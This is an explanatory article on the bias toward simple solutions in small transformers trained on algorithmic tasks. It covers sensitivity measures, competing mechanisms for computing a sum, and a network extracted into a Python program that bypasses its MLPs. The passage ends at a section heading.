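# The bias toward simple solutions in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks

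## Small transformers and the tasks they are trained on

A transformer is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, and today's large language models are transformers with billions of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers also train very small transformers, some with a single layer, on tasks that follow an exact rule, such as adding the last two numbers of a list. Many internal computations would give the right answers, but some experiments find that training often settles on a very short one. This tendency, to the extent that it exists, is the bias toward simple solutions.

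Suppose a network receives the numbers 3, 5, 5, 2 and has to output, at each position, the current number plus the one before it. From the second position on, the correct outputs are 8, 10 and 7. If xₜ is the number at position t and yₜ is the output there, the rule is yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁. A network can follow this rule by adding the two numbers in its last layer. It can also pass them through a nonlinear block whose weights make it perform addition, or divide the sum among several parts that do the same thing. All of these computations produce the same outputs. Which of them does a network contain after training, and why?

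A network's *function* is the relation between its inputs and outputs. Its *mechanism* is the internal computation that produces those outputs, and two different mechanisms can compute the same function.

### The parts of a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its standard network had two stacks of six layers and represented each position in the sequence with 512 numbers. The networks that learn to add are far smaller. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used a modified transformer, designed for conversion into readable code, to add the last two numbers. This network had one layer with two attention heads and two small nonlinear blocks.

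A transformer keeps a running record of values for each position, called the residual stream. The record starts as the input at that position, and each block reads from it and writes its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original input and the outputs of all previous blocks. Information in the stream persists unless a later block cancels it, so an input can reach the last layer unchanged, along what the paper calls the direct path.

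An attention head fetches information from other positions. At position t, it assigns a weight to every position up to and including t, multiplies the value at each position by its weight, and adds up the products. To get the weights, the head computes a score for each position and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum. The weights are therefore never negative and add up to one.

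A fixed-offset head always copies the value a set number of positions back. For the sum, the useful offset is one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built weights for common operations, shows how attention scores can select that position. If the score of position j is 2(t − 1)j − j², which equals (t − 1)² − (j − (t − 1))², it is largest at j = t − 1 and exactly one lower at the two neighbouring positions. A gap of one is too small for softmax, since each neighbour would still get about 37% of the weight that the right position gets. Multiplying all scores by ten cuts that to roughly one part in 22,000. Zhang and colleagues' network can do this more easily because it includes a learned bonus for each offset and its training schedule pushes attention towards all-or-nothing weights.

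The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the nonlinear block, and it works on each position separately. It forms weighted sums of the values in the stream, passes them through a nonlinear function, and forms weighted sums of the results. The usual nonlinear function in these experiments is ReLU, where ReLU(u) is u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Without a nonlinear function, the block could compute only weighted sums of its inputs, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

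The last component is the linear read-out, which some papers call the output head or the unembedding. It computes each output as a weighted sum of the values in the final residual stream. A language model needs one such sum for each word in its vocabulary, while a model that adds two numbers and outputs the total as a single value needs only one.

### Training and its ties

Training starts from random weights. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are; for numerical tasks it is commonly the mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. In the simplest version, each step changes a weight w to w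 − η(g + λw), where g is the slope of the loss with respect to w, η sets the step size and λ sets the strength of the decay. Zhang and colleagues trained on a million sequences, typically ten numbers long, using AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent with built-in weight decay.

Every mechanism that computes the sum exactly has a loss of zero, so the training data don't determine which one the network learns. An inductive bias is anything that makes training more likely to produce one solution than others that fit the data equally well. It can come from the design of the network, the random starting weights, the path of gradient descent, or added regularization such as weight decay. Zhang and colleagues use the term mostly for deliberate constraints, such as removing the MLP. A bias that appears without such intervention is harder to establish.

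### Sums, differences and comparisons

Three tasks are enough to pose the problem: adding the last two numbers, finding their difference, and comparing them. In one version of the comparison, the model must output the larger number. In the other, it must output 1 if the numbers are equal and 0 if they are not.

Most of these tasks come from a benchmark of 62 tasks in *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024). It was written for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The benchmark includes the sum, the difference and the equality test, but its only maximum task takes the largest of all the numbers so far. Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from this benchmark and also trained on finding the larger of the last two numbers.

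Write a for the current number and b for the previous one. On inputs of 0 and 1 there are only four pairs to consider:

| Task | a=0, b=0 | a=1, b=0 | a=0, b=1 | a=1, b=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference, a − b | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Larger of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal or not | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum and difference of a and b are weighted sums, with weights 1 and 1 for the sum and 1 and −1 for the difference. The maximum is not a weighted sum, even with a constant added. Suppose it equaled pa + qb + c for fixed p, q and c. Then (0, 0) gives c = 0, (1, 0) gives p = 1, and (0, 1) gives q = 1, so the formula gives 2 for (1, 1), where the maximum is 1. The best linear approximation, a/2 + b/2 + 1/4, is off by 1/4 on all four pairs. Equality, which is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise, isn't linear either. The first three pairs give the formula 1 − a − b, which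 equals −1 for (1, 1) instead of 1.

Transforming each number separately before adding does not help. For any formula of the form f(a) + g(b), the results for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the results for (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the table, these two totals are 1 and 2 for the maximum, and 2 and 0 for equality, so the nonlinear step has to receive both numbers together.

One ReLU is enough to compute the maximum of two numbers, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The second term adds the difference when a is larger and is zero otherwise. Equality of whole numbers can be tested with three ReLUs. With d = a − b, the expression ReLU(d + 1) − 2ReLU(d) + ReLU(d − 1) is 1 when d is 0 and 0 when d is any other whole number. But when d = 0.5, it gives 0.5 instead of 0. A ReLU network can only compute functions without jumps, and equality jumps from 1 to 0, so Yang and colleagues count their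 equality test as exact only where unequal numbers differ by at least some known amount.

Attention can also supply the nonlinear step, so this argument does not prove that a comparison needs an MLP. Attention weights can depend on the numbers themselves, and a head that puts all its weight on the position with the larger number outputs the maximum directly. The argument also assumes that the output is a plain number. Some networks are classifiers that accept an input when a weighted sum is positive. That threshold is a nonlinear step, and it is enough to compute the maximum when the inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, because a + b − 1/2 is positive exactly when the larger number is 1.

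### Many ways to compute one sum

Consider a one-layer transformer with two heads and an MLP, and suppose that each block writes its result into its own slot of the residual stream. Both heads copy the previous number. The MLP can add a and b exactly, despite its ReLU, by using the identity

u = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u).

Two hidden units can compute the sum u = a + b, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u. For a = 2 and b = −5, the units hold 0 and 3, and their difference is −3. Yang and colleagues give a version with four units, two for each number. One unit is enough if the sum never falls below some value −c, because ReLU(u + c) − c then equals u.

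The read-out can now use four slots, which hold the current number, the output of each head, and the output of the MLP. All the rows below give exactly a + b.

| Implementation | Weight on current number | Weight on head 1 | Weight on head 2 | Weight on MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-out alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate heads share the previous number | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Through the MLP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
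| Half direct, half through the MLP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

These solutions are samples from a continuous range. The answer is right whenever the weight on the current number plus the weight on the MLP equals 1, and the weights on the two heads plus the weight on the MLP also equal 1. That is two conditions on four weights, so two of the weights can take any value. A solution with zero weight on the MLP is a bypass, meaning that the output does not depend on the MLP even though the network has one.

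Trained networks do fall between the rows of the table. In the program that Zhang and colleagues extracted from a network trained on the sum, two heads each copy the previous number, and the read-out gives them weights of 1.00 and 0.01. These weights are rounded, so their total could be exactly 1. This network is close to the first row of the table, with a trace of duplication.

Ordinary soft attention can also compute the sum. A head can divide its weight equally between the current and previous positions, which gives the average of the two numbers, and the read-out can double it. This method cannot compute the difference, because attention weights are never negative. In all the other implementations, flipping the sign of the previous number turns the sum into the difference.

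Trained networks can also differ in less interesting ways. A head can write twice the previous number into the stream while the read-out halves it, and the weights into a ReLU unit can double while the weights out of it halve. Michaud and colleagues attribute the random look of trained weights to such rescalings and to rotations, which leave a network's behaviour unchanged. They trained a recurrent network to add the last five numbers and converted it into code. The raw weights produced a program whose variables start at values such as 198 and 483 and mix at every step. Once they removed the redundant freedom, the program stored the five latest numbers and added them. Differences of this kind hardly count as different mechanisms, but sending the sum through the MLP clearly is a different mechanism. Which differences count depends on what "simple" means.

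The networks in the table give the same output on every input, so test data cannot tell them apart. Researchers have to look inside the network, for example by reading the weights or by ablation, which means removing or replacing a part and checking whether the output changes. If the MLP's contribution is set to zero, the network that uses only the read-out is unaffected, the one that adds through the MLP outputs 0, and the half-and-half network outputs half the correct sum.

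### Why researchers use such small tasks

Researchers know a correct algorithm for adding two numbers before they train a model to do it. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026), a study of transformers on a problem from abstract algebra, says algorithmic tasks suit mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, because researchers can check a proposed mechanism against a known algorithm. Nobody has such an algorithm for ordinary language, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes the lack of a reliable ground truth as a persistent bottleneck for the field. Elhage and colleagues likewise began with the simplest models they could find, which had at most two layers. They left out the MLP, partly because they had been much less successful at understanding it.

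In an addition task, the rule a + b determines every correct output but not how a model computes it. Small tasks have few enough candidate mechanisms that researchers can list them in advance, but a known algorithm may not be the only candidate. In the Coxeter study, the trained model's solution suggested two mathematical results that did not follow immediately from the known algorithm, and the researchers then proved them without the model's help.

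Small networks also take little compute to train, so researchers can do the many runs needed to support a claim about what training *tends* to produce. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that implementation details vary with the random seed and the architecture, while certain low-dimensional structures recur across runs. A single trained network is therefore weak evidence of a bias. The way networks are selected can also affect the result. Michaud and colleagues searched for the smallest recurrent network that could solve each task, so the short programs they obtained are partly a result of that search and cannot be attributed to gradient descent alone.

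It is unclear how far results on such tasks carry over to larger models. *Sparse Transformer* raises this doubt about toy models with hand-crafted tasks in general. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports that transformers trained on one synthetic task at a time often implement short programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer blocks can do. The paper considers it plausible that language models, which learn many tasks at once, contain similar modular sub-programs, but does not test this.

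## What "simplest" can mean

The word "simple" can describe the function a network computes, the mechanism that computes it, or the weights that implement that mechanism. Papers on simplicity bias differ in which of these they measure, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

A *simple function* depends on few of its inputs, rarely changes its output when the input changes slightly, or has a short description. Copying the first bit of a string meets all of these conditions. Kolmogorov complexity formally measures description length as the length of the shortest program that computes the function. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so experimenters use substitutes.

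A *simple mechanism* has few active parts, or becomes a short program when researchers convert the network into code. For example, if the task is to add the last two numbers, a network that uses one fixed-offset attention head and the linear read-out has a simpler mechanism than one that also uses an MLP.

*Simple weights* are small, mostly zero, or form low-rank matrices. The ℓ1 norm measures size by adding the absolute values of the weights, and the squared ℓ2 norm adds their squares. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. If a 64 × 64 matrix has rank 1, all its rows are multiples of a single row, and 128 numbers can describe its 4,096 entries.

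### Sensitivity and noise stability

Most experiments on transformers measure the simplicity of functions, and most of them use sensitivity. For a function f of n bits, the sensitivity at an input x is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ inputs. For two bits, a small table is enough to compute the average sensitivity of AND, which outputs 1 when both bits are 1, and of parity, which outputs 1 when exactly one bit is 1.

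| Input | AND | Flips that change AND | Parity | Flips that change parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | | 1 | | 2 |

The comparison tasks fit into the same table. Taking the larger of two bits has an average sensitivity of 1, like AND. The equality test is parity with its output reversed, so its average sensitivity is 2, the highest possible for two bits.

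The differences grow with string length. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) lists several examples. Average sensitivity is n for the parity of n bits, grows like √n for their majority vote, and is 1 at any length for copying the first bit. A function that depends on only k of its inputs, called k-sparse or a k-junta, has an average sensitivity of at most k. A random Boolean function has an average sensitivity of about n/2, because each flip changes the output with probability one half.

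Another way to compute the same number shows what it rewards. If the bits are coded as −1 and +1, every function is a weighted sum of products of bits, and AND becomes

−1/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 + x₁x₂/2.

The average sensitivity is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the number of bits in its product. For AND, this gives 0 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 2/4 = 1. Parity is a single product, x₁x₂ up to sign, so its average sensitivity is 2. A function with low average sensitivity therefore has most of its weight on products of few bits.

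A function with a short description can still have high sensitivity. Parity of 40 bits has a one-line definition, but its sensitivity is the highest possible for a function of 40 bits. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) note in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* that functions of low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that the converse is not always true.

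Sensitivity is also awkward when inputs and outputs are numbers. Hahn and Rofin's version uses squared changes in the output, so it depends on the output's scale. For two inputs of −1 or +1, their average has a sensitivity of 0.5 and their sum has a sensitivity of 2. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) proposes a measure that disturbs all inputs at once and works for real numbers. It uses two independent vectors, X and Z, whose entries are independent standard normal variables. The vector Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Z is then a noisy copy of X with correlation ρ, and the noise stability of f is the average of f(X)f(Y). For the sum a + b this equals 2ρ, and dividing by its value without noise, which is 2, gives ρ. For the product ab the result is ρ². At ρ = 0.9 the sum keeps 90% of its stability and the product keeps 81%, so the sum is the simpler function by this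 measure too.

### The evidence on functions

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common kind of recurrent network. They first set the weights of untrained networks at random and estimated the sensitivity of the resulting functions, mostly on strings of 20 bits. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity far more often than LSTMs did. With the starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, with transformers somewhat lower.

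They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 randomly labeled 40-bit strings. There are about a trillion 40-bit strings, so the training data leaves the function's output undetermined on almost all of them. Sensitivity rose during training in both kinds of network, but by the time the training error reached zero, the transformers had learned functions with consistently lower sensitivity than the other networks. The experiment used 15 data sets, with 100 trained models for each.

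Hahn and Rofin repeated the test on random functions of 10 bits, which are small enough to check on all 1,024 possible inputs. They trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the inputs, then had it label all 1,024. The function it learned had a lower average sensitivity than the original, and the drop was larger when the training set was smaller. This is the clearest demonstration of a preference among functions, because the training data leave the labels of a known number of inputs open.

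*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to images and text. It measured sensitivity by randomly changing single tokens, the units into which a transformer's input is split. Transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs, MLPs and two kinds of convolutional network. Bhattamishra and colleagues had found low sensitivity less consistently on two sets of film reviews, so the result on real text may depend on the data and the exact measure.

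Theory offers partial support. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped, and its minimum sensitivity is the lowest such number across all inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for sufficiently long inputs, random weights have probability zero of giving a function whose minimum sensitivity is above zero. This implies that transformers should be unable to learn to copy the first bit, a function with a minimum sensitivity of 1 because flipping that bit always changes the output. But transformers learn it easily at practical lengths, so a result about very long inputs is a poor guide to networks that read ten numbers.

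Large language models also seem to rely on few of their inputs. Haris and colleagues gave GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa sequences of 256 tokens and measured the influence of each token, roughly the average slope of the output with respect to it. Between 5 and 10 tokens each carried at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they accounted for at least half of it. Every other token still had some effect. Haris and colleagues also added a loss term that rewards noise stability, and report that training sped up by about 35% on algorithmic tasks such as modular addition and by about 75% on predicting text.

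A related preference appears after training, when a network interprets a new sequence. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on two types of random sequence, one in which each symbol depended only on the previous symbol and one in which it depended on the previous three. A rule that uses three symbols can reproduce any rule that uses one, so both kinds of rule fit a sequence of the simpler type. The trained network still based its predictions on the last symbol alone when that was sufficient. It had learned to choose the simpler hypothesis, which is again a choice between functions.

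### When sensitivity is the wrong measure

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained networks on sparse parity, where the label is the parity of a few hidden bits. With 4 relevant bits among 40 and 30,000 training examples, transformers generalised well to new strings, while LSTMs fitted every training example but did barely better than chance on new ones. The transformers reached perfect accuracy on clean test data even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs learned the task easily and transformers struggled.

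Bhattamishra and colleagues reject the low-sensitivity bias as a direct explanation for the success on sparse parity, even though that function has a sensitivity of only 4 out of a possible 40. A newer experiment shows why the explanation falls short. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers and MLPs on the parity of a hidden half of the input bits. With 16-bit inputs, both networks learned the rule perfectly from 8,000 of the 65,536 possible strings. The parity of 8 bits among 16 has an average sensitivity of 8, the same as a typical random function. A function that outputs 1 only on the training strings labelled 1 fits the data just as well. Only about 4,000 strings have the output 1, each with 16 neighbours, so its average sensitivity is at most about 2 × 4,000 × 16 / 65,536, or roughly 2. A bias toward low sensitivity alone would therefore favour this memorised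 table, but the networks learned the parity instead.

The parity does have a much shorter description than the table. Paren lists rival definitions of a simple function from earlier work, including few straight pieces in the decision boundary, low frequency, low Kolmogorov complexity, and few parameters needed to learn it. He expects these measures to agree closely in practice, except on carefully constructed functions. That exception matters here because algorithmic tasks consist of such functions.

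How easily a transformer learns a task also depends on its components. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced the nonlinear functions in a transformer's attention and MLP with adjustable curves made of straight segments. They tuned the curves for one task, froze them, and trained new networks from scratch. On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, these networks converged two to three times faster than a standard transformer. The gains rarely carried over to other tasks, except closely related ones, such as addition with the digits in normal and in reversed order. Many of the tuned networks did worse than the standard design on other tasks. Teney and colleagues measured speed and accuracy rather than simplicity, but their results make it doubtful that one ranking of functions from simple to complex holds for all transformers.

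### Data that turn the bias into a handicap

A preference for simple functions helps only if the right function is simple. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) built training sets where this preference leads to the wrong answer. They flipped each input bit with probability p but kept the original string's label, then tested the trained networks on strings with no flipped bits.

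Noise of this kind can make a simpler function the better predictor. Take AND on two bits with p = 0.3. If the noisy input is 11, the original was 11 with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so even then the better guess is 0. Always answering 0 is wrong on 25% of the noisy examples, while AND, the function that produced the labels, is wrong on 25.5%. A network that minimises its error on noisy data should therefore learn a constant. When parity produces the labels, no rule predicts them better than parity itself. Its value on the noisy string is right whenever both bits or neither have flipped, which happens with probability 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58.

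Transformers learned sparse parities and majority votes over an odd number of bits, all of which remain the best predictors under noise. On two of the majority tasks, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. On 3,200 random functions that each depended on five to eight bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed on clean data, doing worse the further the sensitivity of the best noisy predictor fell below that of the true function. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation is weak evidence of a simplicity bias, because the true function also tends to be a less accurate predictor in those cases, so any method that minimises the loss would move away from it.

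So they constructed a task in which a rival to the true function predicts the noisy labels about equally well and has far lower sensitivity. Transformers moved towards the rival. LSTMs also missed the true function, but because they memorised the training data. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards high sensitivity, transformers learned the true function, though only for a narrow range of settings. This is better evidence because the two functions differ little in accuracy and changing the preference changed the outcome. The added term mostly failed to help where the simpler rival was much more accurate.

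Paren found that the bias toward simple solutions can hurt performance even without noise in the inputs. He gave networks five weak clues, each a short parity that matched the label 60% of the time, and one strong clue, a longer parity that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, transformers and MLPs both struggled to use the strong clue once it spanned 10 bits. With the shortest weak clues, they failed only once it spanned 14 bits. With fresh examples at every step, the MLPs did better and the transformers often did worse. Training speed explains part of this. In a simpler test with a single clue, the transformer did best with 8,000 examples when the number of training steps was fixed, but it could learn longer parities from larger data sets when the steps increased in proportion. The comparison with MLPs is rough, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different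 regularization.

### From functions to mechanisms

In nearly all of these experiments, the data leave part of the function undetermined, and the network's bias shows in what it computes there. When the task is to add the last two numbers, the data fully determine the function, at least over the range they cover.

A preference for simple functions can't choose among the mechanisms that compute the sum. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe the preference as a prior, a probability P(f) that a random network computes the function f. After training on a data set S, functions that contradict S drop out and the others keep their relative probabilities. If only one function f fits the data, its probability becomes 1, however large or small P(f) was. For a mechanism m that computes f, this leaves

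P(m | S) = P(m | f).

The term P(f) has dropped out, leaving the relative probability of the different mechanisms for one function, which no experiment on sensitivity measures. Noise stability doesn't measure it either, since the sum a + b has a stability of 2ρ whether a network computes it in the read-out, in the MLP or half in each.

A strong preference for a function doesn't imply that the mechanisms that commonly compute it are short. P(f) is the total probability of all the mechanisms that compute f. It can be large because many weight settings implement one short mechanism, or because many convoluted mechanisms compute f.

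The existence of a short program also does not mean that training will find it. Parity has a simple RASP program that works at every input length, as Hahn and Rofin point out, but transformers still have difficulty learning it.

A preference among functions could still affect the mechanism when two mechanisms agree on the range of numbers in the training data but differ outside it. For instance, an MLP that adds with a single ReLU unit is correct only while the sum stays above a certain limit. If no training example goes below that limit, this network fits the data as well as one that adds in the read-out, but the two compute different functions, and a preference for simpler functions could favour the read-out. It could not favour the read-out over an MLP with two ReLU units, which can add correctly for all numbers and so compute the same function. Evidence for a preference among mechanisms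 has to come from inside networks that compute the same function, for example from the length of the programs that researchers extract from them.

### Counting heads, counting weights

Even among networks that compute the same function, "simplest" has no single meaning, because measures of the mechanism and measures of the weights can rank the networks differently. For example, suppose two networks both fetch the previous number, xₜ₋₁. The first uses one fixed-offset head, and the read-out gives it a weight of 1. The second uses two identical copies of that head, and the read-out gives each a weight of 0.5. The first network is simpler by number of heads, but the second is simpler by the squared ℓ2 norm of the read-out weights, which is 1² = 1 for the first and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for the second. The ℓ1 norm of these weights is 1 for both networks, so it ranks them equally.

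If k identical heads each contribute 1/k of the output, the squared ℓ2 norm is 1/k, the ℓ1 norm is 1 and the number of parts is k. The gap between the measures therefore widens as k grows, and the simplest network by the ℓ2 measure is the one that uses all its heads.

The answer changes again if the count includes weights inside the heads. Suppose each head multiplies the number it fetches by a weight v before the read-out multiplies it by w. A single head needs vw = 1, so the smallest value of v² + w² is 2, at v = w = 1. If two heads each supply half the output, each needs vw = 0.5 and has a smallest value of 1, so the pair also totals 2 and duplication no longer has an advantage. Counting the weights that produce the attention pattern as well would give a single head the lower total, since each copy needs its own set.

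The same disagreement affects the four ways of computing the whole sum. The norms in the table count only the read-out weights.

| Implementation | Heads and MLPs in use | ℓ1 norm | Squared ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-out alone | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Duplicate heads share the previous number | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Through the MLP | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Half direct, half through the MLP | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The network with the fewest parts has the largest squared norm. The smallest squared norm for any correct set of read-out weights is 0.6, and the network that reaches it uses every part, with weights of 0.4 on the current number, 0.2 on each head and 0.6 on the MLP. The table understates the norm of the route through the MLP because it leaves out the MLP's internal weights. An MLP that adds with two ReLU units has six internal weights, and if all of them have size 1, the squared norm for that route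 rises from 1 to 7. A claim that training prefers small weights therefore needs to specify the norm and the weights it covers.

Norms can also vary while the function stays the same. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity with different learning rates and strengths of weight decay, and kept only those that learned it almost exactly. Some of these had large weights, while others had small weights and relied on layer normalization, a standard transformer step that divides the values at each position by their spread and so magnifies small differences. For inputs of a given length, networks with smaller weights magnified differences more.

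Counting parts has its own difficulty, because a part can contribute almost nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' network for the sum, the two copying heads have weights of 1.00 and 0.01, which give a squared ℓ2 norm of about 1, twice that of an equal split. The network uses two heads by a strict count, but only one if contributions of 1% are ignored.

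## Networks that skip the nonlinear block on sums and differences

The clearest example of a bypass is a network that Zhang and colleagues trained to add the last two numbers of a sequence, using a modified architecture they call the Discrete Transformer. The network had two MLPs, but neither appears in the Python program they extracted from it. Their revised paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) makes a weaker claim about what this result means than their January 2026 preprint did.

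Zhang and colleagues changed the architecture because ordinary transformers are hard to interpret. An ordinary transformer stores the values at each position as one long vector and often packs several features into overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. When this happens, no single entry holds, for example, the previous input, so a program has no clean variable to use. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* extracts programs from ordinary small GPT-2-style transformers, whereas Zhang and colleagues prevent the overlap.

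### A stream of separate numbers

At each position, the residual stream of the Discrete Transformer is a list of separate numbers that starts with the input. Each block appends its result to the end of the list and leaves the earlier entries unchanged, whereas a block in an ordinary transformer adds its result to the existing values. Zhang and colleagues adapted this list structure, and the way blocks choose their inputs, from *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), which trained an earlier kind of modified transformer and converted it into readable code.

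With two heads and two MLPs in its single layer, the network for the sum ends with a list of five entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| V0 | The current number |
| V1 | Output of head 1 |
| V2 | Output of head 2 |
| V3 | Output of MLP 1 |
| V4 | Output of MLP 2 |

In the paper's notation, the read-out is ŷ = w·h, where h is the final list and w holds the weights. For the network above, it means

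ŷ = w₀V0 + w₁V1 + w₂V2 + w₃V3 + w₄V4.

In a one-layer network, only the read-out uses V3 and V4. If w₃ and w₄ are zero, the output cannot depend on the MLPs. An MLP that produces the same number for every input also has no effect beyond adding a constant.

### How a block chooses its inputs

Each block learns to read only a few entries of the list. For each of its inputs, a block has a row of scores, one per entry. A sampling function S turns the row into weights that add up to one, and the block reads the weighted average of the entries, u = S(W, τ)h, where W contains the scores, h is the list, and τ is a temperature. Lowering the temperature shifts the weights from nearly equal to almost entirely on the entry with the highest score.

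The function S blends two ways of turning scores into weights. Softmax gives every entry at least a little weight. Sparsemax picks the closest set of non-negative weights that add up to one, and this often makes some of them exactly zero. The temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 during training, and the share of sparsemax in the blend is

α = (10 − τ) / (10 − 0.1),

which rises from 0 to 1. Suppose that the scores for three entries are 2, 1 and 0. Training also adds random noise to the scores, so that the network tries out different choices. Without the noise, the weights would be:

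| Temperature | Share of sparsemax | Weight on entry 1 | Weight on entry 2 | Weight on entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The block initially reads something close to the average of all three entries, but by the end it reads just one, which a program can refer to by name.

### Heads that copy and MLPs that calculate

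An attention head uses the same function S to choose a position. It selects one number from the list at each position and encodes it as a vector with a learned piecewise-linear map, because single numbers work poorly in the dot products that attention relies on. The score of a position is the dot product of two such vectors, scaled by the square root of their length, plus a learned bonus for the offset. As the temperature falls, the head's choice narrows to a single position, and the head copies the number there.

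The head has no weights that could change this number, so it cannot double a value for the read-out to halve. The falling temperature also rules out dividing attention equally between two numbers and doubling the average.

The MLPs do the arithmetic. Each one usually reads two numbers, passes them through a small hidden layer and outputs one number:

o = W₂σ(W₁u + b₁) + b₂,

where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of inputs and hidden units small on purpose. They wanted the network to break a complicated function into simple steps, each of which a search for formulas could recover.

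Even such a small MLP can compute a + b, where a is the current number and b the previous one, since two ReLU units are enough. The network can therefore do the addition in the read-out, in an MLP, or partly in each.

### Training

Zhang and colleagues trained most of their networks for 50 passes over a million sequences, typically of ten numbers. Each update used 512 sequences, for a total of roughly 98,000 updates. They used AdamW to minimise the mean squared error and lowered the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.000001. The networks for gravity and free-body motion trained for 100 passes and started at a learning rate of 0.01. The temperature fell by the same factor at each step of the schedule, so it reached 1 about halfway through. By then, sparsemax made up about nine tenths of the blend.

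The search for each task covered one or two layers, two or three heads per layer, and two or three MLPs per layer. The network for the sum has the smallest of these combinations. Each experiment used three random seeds, and the reported performance is their average. Further analysis used the checkpoint with the best validation performance.

They also tracked when the networks' inputs became fixed. At each epoch, they compared the usual loss with the loss when every block reads only its highest-scoring entry. The usual loss fell first, and the gap between the two closed slightly later. Around the same time, the highest-scoring entries became the ones that the blocks would read at the end of training. The delay was clearest on harder tasks, such as simulating a spring. The networks could thus produce good answers while their blocks still read mixtures of entries, and the mechanism became discrete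 afterwards, as the temperature fell.

### From weights to a program

Zhang and colleagues start extraction with the heads, recording where each one attends on the validation data. They test for two patterns, the fixed offset and a windowed extremum, in which the head attends to the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. A head passes a test if it follows the pattern often enough.

Some heads match neither pattern. In the network for the logical AND of two bits, for example, one head had a disordered attention pattern, but neither the later blocks nor the read-out used its output. Zhang and colleagues report that all the unmatched heads in their benchmark were either unused in this way or had negligible outputs.

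Symbolic regression is used for the MLPs. The inputs and outputs of each MLP go to PySR, a program that evolves a population of formulas and keeps the ones that fit. For nonlinear tasks, PySR can also use ReLU in its formulas.

Then they prune the read-out by discarding every term whose weight is smaller than a threshold. From the remaining terms, they work backwards through the network, replacing each entry with the head or formula that produced it, until only the raw inputs are left. The result is a Python program, and a standard algebra package simplifies its formula. The printed programs show weights rounded to two decimal places.

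### The program for the sum

The extracted program for the sum of the last two numbers has three working steps:

1. V1 is the previous number.
2. V2 is also the previous number.
3. The output is 1.00·V0 + 1.00·V1 + 0.01·V2.

For the sequence 3, 5, 5, 2, V0 holds the sequence, and V1 and V2 both hold 0, 3, 5, 5. At the second position, the printed weights give 5 + 3 + 0.03 = 8.03. The extra 0.03 comes from rounding the weights for print. Zhang and colleagues report a root mean squared error of about 0.00008 for the extracted program, and the simplified formula is exactly a + b.

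The program contains no MLP term, so all the addition happens in the read-out. Removing the duplicate head, V2, would shorten the program further.

### Running totals and a spring

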